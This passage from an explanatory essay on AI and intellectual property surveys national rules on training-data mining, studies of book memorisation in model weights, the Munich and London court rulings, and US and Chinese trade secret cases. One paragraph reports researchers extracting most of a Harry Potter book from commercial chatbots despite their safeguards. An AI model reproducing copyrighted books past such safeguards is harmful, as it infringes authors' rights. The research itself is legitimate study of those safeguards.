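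The published summaries are not designed for checking whether developers have respected owners' opt-outs, although Szpunar suggests that owners use them this way. The Commission's template asks large developers to name the top tenth of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content. A publisher with a million articles might be on the list, but a novelist who posted one story on her own website probably would not, and neither would learn which texts the developer had copied. Developers may describe private datasets in general terms.

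*Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (Kochetkov, 2026) examined 40 laws, rulings and policy documents from the EU, the United States and elsewhere, and found that none created a general duty to credit authors whose works are used in training. Kochetkov also points out that owners cannot independently inspect training data, so the summary is their only routine source of information. Requiring developers to answer specific questions, such as whether they had copied anything from a named website, would help owners more.

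### Analysis without asking

Japan and Singapore allow commercial mining without giving owners a right to opt out.

Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act, in force since 2019, permits people to use a work for any purpose other than enjoying the thoughts or feelings it expresses, or letting others enjoy them. It lists data analysis as an example of a permitted use. Reading a novel is enjoyment in this sense, but using a program to count its adjectives is not. The exception does not apply if the use would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests.

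Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs explained both limits in guidance issued in 2024. A developer that trains a model to reproduce one illustrator's expression also intends people to enjoy that expression, so the exception doesn't cover the training. A developer causes unreasonable prejudice if it copies a database that the owner sells for data analysis, because the developer is one of the owner's potential customers. Under the guidance, an owner's objection alone is not enough to remove the exception.

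The company in the example is therefore probably safe in Japan, unless the publisher sells its archive as training data or is preparing to. In that case, if the publisher has also blocked crawlers to protect those sales, it has a strong argument that the copying unreasonably prejudices its interests. The guidance does not bind judges, so a court could decide differently.

Japan's Article 30-4 doesn't expressly require a lawful source, but the later guidance urges developers not to collect works from sites they know to be infringing. Kyrychenko and colleagues repeat a report that a Japanese minister said AI companies could use "whatever they want", even from illegal sites. That remark leaves out both of the Act's limits.

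Section 244 of Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 permits copying for "computational data analysis". The main condition is that the analyst has lawful access to the source, which rules out, for example, bypassing a paywall. The analyst must not use the copies for any other purpose, and may share them only to have the results checked or for joint research. If the source was an infringing copy, the analyst must generally not have known it.

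Contracts cannot override Singapore's exception, so a ban on AI training in a website's terms has no effect there. A robots.txt file probably has no effect either, since it is only a request to crawlers and doesn't block them. The company in the example may therefore copy the articles for free. The publisher could put them behind a paywall, but it would then lose the non-paying readers who see its advertisements.

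### Britain, Australia and the licence

Since 2014, Britain has allowed text and data mining without a licence only for non-commercial research. In 2022 the government announced that it would allow such mining for any purpose, but it dropped the plan the following year after musicians and publishers protested. In December 2024 a new government consulted on four options: no change, requiring licences in all cases, a broad exception, or an exception that lets rights holders opt out and imposes some transparency duties. It preferred the last option, which resembles the EU's rules.

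The consultation drew more than 11,500 responses. *Who Owns the Knowledge* (Kochetkov, 2025) reports that 88% supported compulsory licensing and only 3% supported the government's preferred option. These figures are good evidence of how strongly creators opposed the plan, but poor evidence of what the wider public thought, because people chose whether to respond and those whose income depends on copyright had the most reason to. This weakens Kochetkov's view that the result looks like a public mandate.

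Parliament then argued for months over the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, because the House of Lords wanted to make developers disclose the works they used. The final Act required ministers only to publish an economic assessment and a report. In the report, published in March 2026, the government said it no longer had a preferred option and would gather more evidence before changing the law.

Britain therefore still has no general exception for commercial mining, and the company in the example would need a licence. The court did not rule on this in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the best-known British case, because Getty dropped its claim about training. British organisations representing authors and publishers are developing a collective licence, under which a developer could pay one body to use many owners' works.

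Australia also has no general exception for data mining, and no general fair-use defence. Its narrower exceptions, such as the one for research or study, are unlikely to cover a company that sells a chatbot. The Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, raised the idea of a mining exception in August 2025. The attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, ruled it out that October and asked a group of experts and industry representatives to consider a paid collective licence instead. South Korea's copyright commission has told developers to seek permission, according to Kyrychenko and colleagues, but its guidelines are not law, and Korea has a fair-use provision that a developer could rely on.

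### India's compulsory licence

In December 2025 a committee set up by India's industry department proposed giving developers an automatic licence to train on every copyrighted work they could lawfully access. Owners could not refuse, but they would have a legal right to royalties once a developer earned money from its model. Officials would set the rate as a share of the developer's revenue, and a central body would collect the money and pass it to owners through organisations for each type of work.

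Nasscom, which represents India's technology companies, dissented from the proposal and wanted a data-mining exception with opt-outs instead. The proposal is not law, so Indian courts have to apply the existing exceptions. The news agency ANI sued OpenAI in Delhi in 2024 over the use of its articles.

The payments might be small. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion and pays 1% of it, or $100 million. Divided equally among 50 million works, that is $2 each. The Anthropic settlement paid about 1,500 times as much per book, though that was for past downloads. A real scheme could pay more for a novel than for a blog post, but someone would have to set the rates.

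### A million articles under eight systems

| Place | May the company train on the articles without permission? | Must it pay the publisher? |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | No, if the opt-out is valid | Yes, if the publisher agrees to a licence |
| Japan | Probably, unless this unreasonably prejudices the publisher | No, if the exception applies |
| Singapore | Yes, if it had lawful access | No |
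| Britain | No; the exception covers only non-commercial research | Yes, if the publisher agrees to a licence |
| Australia | Probably not; no exception seems to fit | Yes, if the publisher agrees to a licence |
| India, under the proposal | Yes, if it had lawful access | Yes, a royalty set by officials |
| United States | Uncertain; it depends on fair use | Not if the use is fair |
| China | Uncertain; no listed exception covers training | Uncertain |

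The opt-out makes the clearest difference in the EU, where the company could have trained on the articles for free if the publisher had not opted out. In Britain, the company would have needed permission either way.

### Who should have to act first?

The debate between opt-outs and licences is partly about whether developers should have to ask or copyright owners should have to object. One licence can cover a million articles from a single publisher, but asking a million bloggers is impractical, as Chinese supporters of free training also argued. This is the best argument for letting developers copy unless someone objects. However, bloggers are less likely than a newspaper to know what robots.txt is, so their failure to object is weak evidence that they agree.

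Many authors think an opt-out reverses the usual rule of copyright, which is that people who want to copy a work must ask first. Some lawyers add that the Berne Convention prohibits countries from making authors' rights depend on formalities. Defenders reply that authors have the right without doing anything, and that the opt-out only narrows an exception to it. This argument may answer the treaty objection, but it doesn't make the opt-out easier to use.

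Developers stress what a country loses by adopting strict rules. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy paper funded by Meta, argues that restrictive countries give up the chance to develop models that understand their own languages and cultures. Biga accepts that no rule can fully satisfy both sides, and considers the EU's opt-out a balanced compromise, provided that everyone knows which signals count. He adds that even with a broad exception, authors can still sue over what a model produces. However, such lawsuits would not help against market dilution.

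An opt-out also brings in money only if the developer needs the work enough to pay for it. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counts 34 assumptions about markets in Szpunar's opinion, 18 of them without a source. The most important is that publishers can bargain with companies like Google. Schrepel says no competition authority has found that they can. A large newspaper with fresh reporting may have some bargaining power, but a developer that has trained its model on the rest of the web will hardly need one small site about Lake Balaton.

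Journalists are in a stronger position when they act together. Solmecke (2026), in *KI-Training, Chatbots und Web-Crawling*, an article for a German journalists' association, notes that AI systems need a constant supply of current, accurate writing. Developers therefore have some interest in keeping newspapers in business, but each would rather its competitors paid. A compulsory payment prevents developers from leaving the bill to others, and also saves them from having to find millions of copyright owners.

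The drawback is that authors lose the right to refuse. A novelist who objects to training on principle would still object if paid $2. EU law might not allow a scheme like India's for press publishers. In a Belgian case that doesn't concern AI training, Szpunar advised that countries may supervise negotiations over payment, but that a publisher must remain able to refuse permission or give it for free. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026) explains his opinion, which also isn't binding.

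Researchers have reasons to support both exceptions for copying and a right to refuse it. They need to analyse large numbers of works, and Article 3 lets them do so without asking thousands of publishers for permission. The British exception covers only non-commercial research, so it is less useful to a university that works with a company. But researchers are also authors, and Kochetkov points out that many of them publish openly in exchange for credit, which a chatbot may not give them. He wants them to be able to refuse the use of their work in AI training. If many refused, the models that other scientists use would contain less information about recent research.

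The Nordic countries have long used a compromise for purposes such as photocopying and broadcasting. A collecting society that represents many owners can license a whole class of works, including those of non-members, and owners who object can withdraw. If AI training were licensed this way, bloggers who said nothing would be paid and novelists could still refuse. This would be fairer than the EU's rule or India's proposal, but the society would need to know which works each developer had used, and developers do not yet have to publish that anywhere in the EU.

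## Does a trained model contain copies of the works it was trained on?

A developer can delete its training files once a model is finished, but it keeps the model and may distribute it to millions of people. If the weights contain copies of books or songs, permission to train may not be enough to make the model lawful. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books and found that both sides in American lawsuits describe models too simply. Authors tend to call language models giant copying machines, while developers say that weights hold only statistical correlations.

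### How a passage can stay in the weights

Each training step adjusts the weights to make the token that comes next in the training text a little more probable. A model usually keeps only something general from a sentence that appears once, such as a hint about grammar. But a famous speech may appear in the training data thousands of times, and each repetition pushes the weights towards the same tokens in the same order. Eventually, when someone supplies the opening words, the model assigns almost all the probability to the right token at each step and can reproduce the rest. Nobody could find the speech by searching the file of weights, because it exists only as a pattern in numbers that the model also uses for other text.

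Cooper and colleagues found several signs of this effect. The seven largest models they tested, from four companies, had all memorised the same two parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both of which contain lines that people often quote online. Phi 4, which its developer did not train on whole copyrighted books, could still reproduce parts of a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates. Those parts were quotations from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, which probably appeared elsewhere in the model's training data.

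Repetition in the training data only partly explains what a model memorises. Larger models generally memorise more, and Meta's newer Llama models memorised more than older ones of similar size, although Meta trained them all on Books3. Researchers do not fully understand why models memorise some passages and not others.

### Fifty tokens in a row

The probability that a model reproduces a passage exactly is the product of the probabilities it gives each token, based on the text before it. If a passage has 50 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.99, the probability of reproducing the passage is 0.99^50, or about 0.61. At 0.9 per token, it is about 0.005, or one attempt in 200. A model can therefore reproduce even a short paragraph reliably only if it gives every token a probability close to 1.

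Cooper and colleagues gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted those 50 as memorised if the probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 0.87 per token. They repeated the test every ten characters through the book. They used open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, so they could calculate the probabilities directly instead of generating thousands of answers.

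A threshold of one in a thousand is far above what chance would produce. When the researchers ran the same test on a novel published after Llama 3.1 was trained, every passage fell short of the threshold by a factor of more than a trillion, except the copyright notice and some popular quotations.

| Book | Model | Share of the book memorised |
|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | Llama 3.1 70B | 96% |
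| *The Alchemist* | Llama 3.1 70B | 49% |
| *The Alchemist* | Qwen 2.5 72B | 6% |
| *The Alchemist* | DeepSeek V1 67B | 4% |
| *Beloved* | Llama 3.1 70B | 12.5% |
| *Sandman Slim* | Llama 3.1 70B | Under 0.4% |

*Harry Potter* is an extreme case. Starting from the first few words of the first chapter, Llama 3.1 70B generated a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages. Most of the 200 books were more like Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which is consistent with the evidence in his lawsuit against Meta, where targeted prompts extracted very little text.

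However, a low figure does not prove that the rest of a book is absent from the model. When the researchers gave Llama 800 tokens of *Beloved* at a time instead of 50, the memorised share rose from 12.5% to nearly 80%. The sample is also a poor basis for estimating how many books a typical model memorises, because the researchers chose half of the titles deliberately, including many popular ones.

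Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reproducing books, but they do not always work. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four systems in August and September 2025. Counting only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words, they recovered 95.8% of the first *Harry Potter* book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Claude also produced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, the last two of which are out of copyright in the United States. For most of the eleven copyrighted books, though, most attempts recovered 10% or less.

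These figures cannot be used to rank the four models, because the researchers used different settings for each. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0% measures what the system released rather than what its weights contained. Recovering *Harry Potter* from Claude cost about $120, far more than a paperback, so few readers would extract a novel instead of buying it. The experiment is more useful as evidence of what the weights contain, at least for models that developers have since replaced.

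### Munich and London disagree

In November 2025 two European courts ruled, a week apart, on whether a trained model is a copy of the works it was trained on. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, the Munich Regional Court found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained copies of song lyrics. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued over nine songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple queries.

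Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* explains that the court found the song lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in the models and held that this was reproduction under copyright law. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the probabilities of the memorised tokens were "often close to 100%". Lyrics are especially easy to memorise because they are short and many websites reprint them.

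OpenAI relied on the German version of the EU's text-and-data-mining exception. The court accepted that the exception covers copying works to assemble training data, but held that it does not cover keeping lyrics in the finished model, because that serves no further analysis. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) describes the ruling more broadly, as excluding the training process itself from the exception. The narrower reading fits the court's reasoning better, because that reasoning applies only to models that have memorised lyrics.

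Wyczik argues in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that the court mistook an incidental effect of training for copying, and so undermined the purpose of the exception. He has a point, because a developer can't know in advance which of a million works its model will memorise. But the measurements suggest that little text can be recovered from a model for most books, so the exception would still cover most of what a developer trains on. And an author whose lyrics appear on a user's screen loses the same control over them whether or not the developer intended it.

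The English case, *Getty Images v Stability AI*, concerned Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model. Getty, a photo agency, dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It kept its claim of secondary infringement, which covers people who import or deal in an article that they know, or have reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". Under the 1988 copyright act, an imported article can be an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the model's weights met this definition. It did not argue that the weights stored its photographs, as Faegre Drinker (2025) points out.

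Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an "article" can be intangible, so a file of weights could qualify. But she held that an infringing copy must contain or be a reproduction of the work, and found that the weights did not store or reproduce the photographs.

| | *GEMA v OpenAI* | *Getty v Stability AI* |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Lyrics of nine songs | Photographs |
| Claimant's argument | The models contain the lyrics | Making the model in Britain would have infringed copyright |
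| Legal question | Did OpenAI reproduce the lyrics? | Did Stability import or deal in an infringing copy? |
| Finding about the weights | They contain the lyrics | They do not contain the photographs |

The rulings differ mostly because of the facts and the parties' arguments. GEMA had lyrics that the model in its case reproduced nearly word for word, whereas Getty did not claim that Stable Diffusion contained any photograph. If Getty had shown that the model could reproduce a particular photograph almost exactly, Smith would have had to decide whether the weights stored it. The Munich court relied on the fact that people could recover the lyrics, so its reasoning would not help the owner of a photograph that nobody can recover.

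Differences between the statutes also matter. EU law covers indirect reproduction in any form, which makes it easier to treat a pattern of weights as a copy. The British provision is narrower in one way, because it concerns dealing in an infringing copy. But it also allowed Getty to argue, as GEMA did not need to, that a model made unlawfully could be an infringing copy even though it contains no photographs.

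Getty did win on a smaller point, because older versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes generated pictures with its watermark, and this infringed its trade mark in limited circumstances. Like the quotations from *Beloved*, the watermark probably survived because it appeared so often in the training data.

### The appeals and a second German case

Both rulings may change on appeal. Smith gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025, writing that "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ" on the meaning of "infringing copy" (High Court of England and Wales, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, 2025). Getty argues that an infringing copy need not be an actual copy (Tobitt, 2025). The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*).

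A victory for Getty would affect far more models than the Munich ruling. A British importer might infringe copyright by importing any model whose developer copied protected works to train it, even if nobody could recover a single picture from the model. But a victory would not establish that Stable Diffusion contains Getty's photographs.

*GEMA v OpenAI* was still under appeal in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). By then the Munich court had ruled against Suno, an American company whose model generates music, in a case over six songs including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". The same chamber decided both cases, so the Suno ruling does not independently support the OpenAI one.

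In the Suno case, the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards some detail but is still a copy. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) says this directly contradicts *Getty*. That overstates the conflict, because Getty never argued that the model stored its pictures.

The comparison with an MP3 works for a memorised song but not for the training data as a whole. Llama 3.1 70B has 70 billion weights, which take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Meta trained it on roughly 15 trillion tokens, or about 60,000 gigabytes of text at four bytes per token. The text is more than 400 times as large as the model, too much for any compression method to preserve in full. But the first *Harry Potter* book takes up about half a megabyte, so the model's size doesn't rule out its containing that book.

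### What follows if a model is a copy

Utsunomiya and colleagues argue that weights can meet the American definition of a copy, because they are lasting files from which a computer can recover text. They cite a 1998 case in which a federal appeals court held that files of instructions for new levels of the game *Duke Nukem 3D* infringed copyright, although they contained none of the game's artwork. The argument is convincing for a book like *Harry Potter*, but it doesn't show that a model is a copy of a book that nobody can recover from it.

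A model could also be a derivative work, meaning a new work based on an older one, if it includes a substantial amount of the older work's protected expression. Cooper and colleagues think Llama 3.1 70B may be a derivative work of *Harry Potter*, but note that American courts have so far not been receptive to such arguments.

The main practical consequence would be liability for distribution. A company that offers a chatbot keeps the model's weights on its own servers, whereas the developer of an open-weight model gives them to everyone who downloads the model. Cooper and colleagues suppose that people have downloaded Llama 3.1 70B a million times. If the model is a copy of *Harry Potter*, each download is a potentially infringing distribution of the book.

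American courts count statutory damages per work, so this does not mean a million awards. The number of memorised books matters more. If a model had memorised substantial parts of 10,000 registered books, the total could be from $7.5 million to $1.5 billion.

Fair use might still protect the developer, but a judge would have to consider the model separately from the training copies. Anthropic kept its training copies inside the company, whereas an open-weight model is itself the product. Still, it would be odd for copyright law to punish a developer for sharing a model while excusing a competitor whose model memorised a book just as fully but is available only through a chatbot. Cooper and colleagues see no good policy reason for that difference.

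Authors would also find it hard to sue together. The class in *Bartz* could rely on a list of downloaded books, but whether a model contains a book varies by title, even for the same author, so each owner might need separate measurements.

### Destroying a model

American judges may order infringing copies destroyed, as they have with bootleg DVDs, and Cooper and colleagues point out that the same power could extend to a model. The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection agency, set a precedent outside copyright in 2021 when it required the photo app Everalbum to delete face-recognition models built from users' pictures without proper consent.

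Destroying a general chatbot because it had memorised one novel would be a much harsher remedy. It would also destroy everything the model had learned from other sources and deprive users who never wanted the novel of the chatbot. Judges have discretion over destruction, so they could instead order the developer to pay, license the book or retrain the model. Destruction would be easier to justify for a small add-on trained to reproduce a single character, like the Ultraman models that a Chinese court ordered a platform to delete.

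The Munich court has already come close to ordering a model's withdrawal. It told Suno to stop storing the six songs as parameters and to stop offering that model in Germany, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250 000 euro penalty*. The order was not yet enforceable at the time of the ruling, according to JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA protected music*. In the earlier case, the court barred OpenAI from storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany. OpenAI might comply by keeping the models elsewhere, but it would still have to stop ChatGPT from giving the lyrics to German users.

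### Can a developer remove the copy later?

Utsunomiya and colleagues argue that no later repair can undo infringement committed during training. They consider "unlearning", a technique for removing the influence of particular works from a trained model. Even if unlearning worked perfectly, so that the model answered every question exactly as if it had never been trained on those works, they maintain that the developer would remain liable, because the developer had already infringed when it copied the works.

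They are right about the original copying, but they also treat the repaired model as a continuing copy because someone might still recover the text from its weights. This conflicts with their own assumption that the model behaves exactly like one that never encountered the novel. If it does, no prompt can recover the novel from it, and there is little reason to say the weights still contain it. The judge in *Getty* said a model stops being an infringing copy once it no longer contains the copy, according to Mondaq's *Getty Image loses copyright infringement claim against Stability AI*.

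Their argument is stronger against filters, which block an answer but leave the weights unchanged. If the Munich court is right that memorised lyrics are copies, a filter hides those copies from users, but the model still stores them. The experiments on commercial models also give courts a reason not to treat a model's refusal to reproduce a book as proof that the model doesn't contain it.

Utsunomiya and colleagues also assume that unauthorised training is infringement, which the judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* rejected on the evidence before them. If the training was lawful, there is no earlier infringement to undo, and removing a memorised book could prevent liability for the model altogether. Even if the training was unlawful, removing the book would give a judge less reason to order the model destroyed.

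Perfect unlearning, the complete removal of particular data from a trained model, is still only assumed to be possible. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* notes that data is hard to remove from a trained model, but that providers must still prevent further infringement through filters, licences or retraining. A licence makes storing the lyrics lawful, while retraining the model without the lyrics removes them but costs much more.

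Developers can reduce memorisation before training by removing duplicates from their data. Cooper and colleagues suggest that legislators may want to protect developers from ruinous liability for memorised text, but might give less protection to those who increased the risk, for example by deliberately repeating particular books in the training data.

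## When is taking a trade secret a crime in the United States and China?

AI developers also have their own information to protect. The weights of a leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to compute, and anyone who copies the file can run the model without paying for that. Copyright may not cover weights, because a training program rather than a human author sets the numbers, so developers rely mainly on secrecy. Both the United States and China can imprison a person for copying a trade secret, and both call it "theft", although neither country's criminal law treats copyright infringement as theft.

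### The three-part test

The World Trade Organization's 1994 treaty on intellectual property sets three conditions for protecting undisclosed information. The information must be secret, meaning that people in the field do not generally know it and cannot easily find it out. It must have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. American, Chinese and EU law use close variants of this test.

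The cook in Moore's example would have taken reasonable steps to protect her noodle recipe if she kept it in a locked drawer and made her staff promise not to reveal it, but not if she printed it on the menu. The steps need not be perfect, so a burglar couldn't defend himself by arguing that she could have bought a better lock.

Failed experiments can be trade secrets too. Until 2017 Chinese law also required a secret to have "practical utility", and China IPR's *New Trade Secret Protection Rules in China* (2026) explains that dropping this requirement made it possible to protect them. For example, a rival that took an AI company's records of which training methods don't work could avoid months of wasted computing.

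A competitor who invents the same recipe independently does nothing wrong, because he has taken nothing from the cook. He may also reverse engineer the recipe, for example by buying a bowl of noodles and working out the spices by tasting, because he is studying something he bought. Allowing both also preserves the incentive to apply for patents, a reason the US Supreme Court relied on in *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974). An inventor who wants a patent must publish the invention and accept that the right will expire. If secrecy gave equally strong protection without publication or a time limit, few inventors would apply for patents.

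American law expressly excludes independent development and reverse engineering from its definition of improper means. Chinese administrative rules that took effect in June 2026 also treat both as generally lawful, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China's State Administration for Market Regulation Releases Regulations* (2026). In the Chinese rules, reverse engineering covers taking apart a product obtained through public channels. AI companies disagree about whether training on a rival chatbot's answers is a lawful form of reverse engineering.

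### Is a trade secret property?

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property. Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data before it could sell its pesticides. A 1978 law let the agency publish much of a company's data and use it, with some compensation to the company, to assess a rival's product. Monsanto argued that the law took its property, which the US Constitution allows only if the government pays for it.

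Justice Blackmun agreed that the data were property under Missouri law, noting that a company can sell a trade secret or put it in a trust, and that a trustee can take it over in a bankruptcy. He added that the right to exclude others is central to a trade secret, so the holder loses the property right once others are allowed to know or use the data. But Monsanto could claim a taking only for data it had submitted between 1972 and 1978, when a statute promised confidentiality. It had submitted the earlier data without such a promise, and the later data knowing what the agency might do with them.

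The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016, by contrast, forbids certain conduct, including unauthorised copying of files that contain a secret. Its preamble states that it should not create any exclusive right to the information, so that others remain free to discover it. The directive creates no crimes and leaves criminal law to the member states.

This difference rarely matters between competitors, since both systems allow independent discovery and forbid bribing a rival's engineer. It matters more when a government makes a company reveal its secrets, because an American company can then demand compensation for lost property. The Supreme Court's decision is compatible with *Dowling*, which Blackmun wrote a year later. He held that infringing a copyright is not the same as stealing goods, but did not deny that a copyright is property.

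### Two federal crimes and a civil claim

Congress passed the Economic Espionage Act in 1996. Its general offence is section 1832, whose text appears in the University of Iowa's *18 U.S.C. § 1832. Theft of trade secrets*. The first paragraph applies to anyone who "steals" a secret, takes it without authority or gets it by fraud. The second applies to anyone who, without authority, "copies, duplicates, sketches, draws, photographs, downloads, uploads" a secret or sends it to someone else. The third applies to anyone who knowingly receives or buys a stolen secret.

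The prosecutor must also prove that the defendant meant to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner. An engineer who takes a model's weights home out of curiosity may lose her job and face a civil claim, but she has not committed this crime. The prosecutor does not have to prove that the owner lost the information.

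The secret must relate to a product or service used, or intended for use, in interstate or foreign commerce. Congress loosened this requirement in 2012, after the appeals court in Aleynikov's case held that the earlier wording did not cover a trading system that Goldman Sachs used only internally.

Section 1831, on economic espionage, covers the same acts but requires that the defendant intended or knew the crime would benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent, according to Counsel Stack's *18 U.S.C. § 1831*. It carries up to 15 years in prison, compared with 10 under section 1832. A company convicted under section 1832 can be fined $5 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is larger. That value includes the research costs the company avoided, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §1832*.

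The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets trade secret owners sue in federal court. They can recover their losses and the copier's profits, and if the copier acted wilfully and maliciously, the judge can add up to twice that amount. A judge can forbid a former employee from using a secret, but cannot stop him from taking a new job merely because of what he knows.

### Linwei Ding and Google's files

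The best-known American prosecution over AI secrets concerns Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* reports that he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described the chips and software that Google's data centres use to train large models. According to the 2024 indictment, Ding pasted text from Google's files into a notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his personal account. He founded a Chinese company, Zhisuan, in 2023, and downloaded the files to his own computer that December, shortly before he resigned.

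In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* calls his conduct "a calculated breach of trust".

The judge was Vince Chhabria, who had also decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. On 20 August he threw out the seven espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. He upheld the seven theft convictions, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) explains. Ding had applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Chinese government, and his company's documents discussed building a computing platform suited to China's needs. But Chhabria found that this did not establish what Ding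 knew or intended at the relevant time. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes him describing the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison minus one day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay about $189,000 in restitution. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports a fine of $25,000, but Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports $2,500. Each of the seven remaining counts carried up to ten years in prison.

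In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* adds that Ding was appealing his conviction. The State Department can impose these sanctions without proving espionage to a jury, so they do not contradict Chhabria's ruling.

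### An interview presentation at OpenAI

Most trade secret disputes arise from employees changing jobs, and a new employer is not liable for everything they did before they left. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI's staff to get source code and other secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend it. She wrote that xAI had identified no misconduct by OpenAI, only "eight former xAI employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code*, 2026).

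The amended complaint focused on Xuechen Li, a senior engineer who gave a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI argued that OpenAI wanted to learn how it had trained Grok 4, which was better than ChatGPT at complex reasoning. In June Lin dismissed the case for good. She reasoned that employers routinely ask candidates about their past work, and that nothing suggested OpenAI had pushed Li to reveal secrets or that its engineers knew he might have done so. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI says Li never worked there, and that Li denies wrongdoing in a separate suit by xAI.

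The litigator Sarah Tishler said that xAI had to show that OpenAI received and used the secrets (Beck Reed Riden, *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit*). Under the statute, knowingly acquiring a secret by improper means is enough on its own, but xAI had not shown that either.

Use of a trade secret can be especially hard to prove in AI cases, as Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* points out. An engineer can open a rival's chip and compare the circuits, but a model's weights are billions of numbers that don't record the training method that produced them. Two companies can also reach similar results by different methods, so a sudden improvement in a rival's chatbot is weak evidence of copying. The owner would need the rival's code and training records, which American courts normally order a company to hand over only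 after the complaint has survived a motion to dismiss.

### What a Chinese claimant has to prove

China's main civil statute on trade secrets is the Anti-Unfair Competition Law. Article 10 forbids obtaining a secret by "theft, bribery, fraud, coercion, electronic intrusion or other improper means", as translated in China IP Law Update's *China's National People's Congress Passes Amended Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2025). It also forbids using or disclosing a secret obtained this way, breaking a duty of confidentiality, and inducing somebody else to break one. If the copying was intentional and serious, a court can award up to five times the owner's loss or the copier's profit. If neither figure is clear, it can award up to 5 million yuan, about $700,000.

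Article 39 shifts part of the burden of proof to the defendant. Suppose an engineer leaves a chip company for a startup that soon sells a very similar chip. If the old employer gives preliminary evidence that it protected the design and reasonably shows that someone infringed the secret, the startup must prove that the design was not a trade secret. If the employer also shows that the startup had an opportunity to get the design and used substantially the same information, the startup must prove that it did not infringe, for example with dated records of its own research.

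American owners get no such help, but they can demand the other side's internal documents before trial, which Chinese owners mostly cannot do. The Chinese rule is, in principle, a reasonable substitute for that power. China's legislature introduced it in 2019, and a 2020 trade agreement with the United States also called for it. China IPR reports that courts have applied it unevenly and that some Chinese academics object to it because American law has no equivalent. The rule might not have saved xAI's case, since xAI had no evidence that OpenAI was using the same information.

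Chinese market regulators can also act without a lawsuit. Rules that took effect in June 2026, replacing those from 1995, list data, algorithms and computer code as possible trade secrets. Under these rules, improper means include copying a secret without permission and sending it to an outside cloud account without permission, as Ding did with Google's files. Regulators can impose fines of up to 5 million yuan and order a company to destroy products that contain the secret, but they cannot award damages to the owner.

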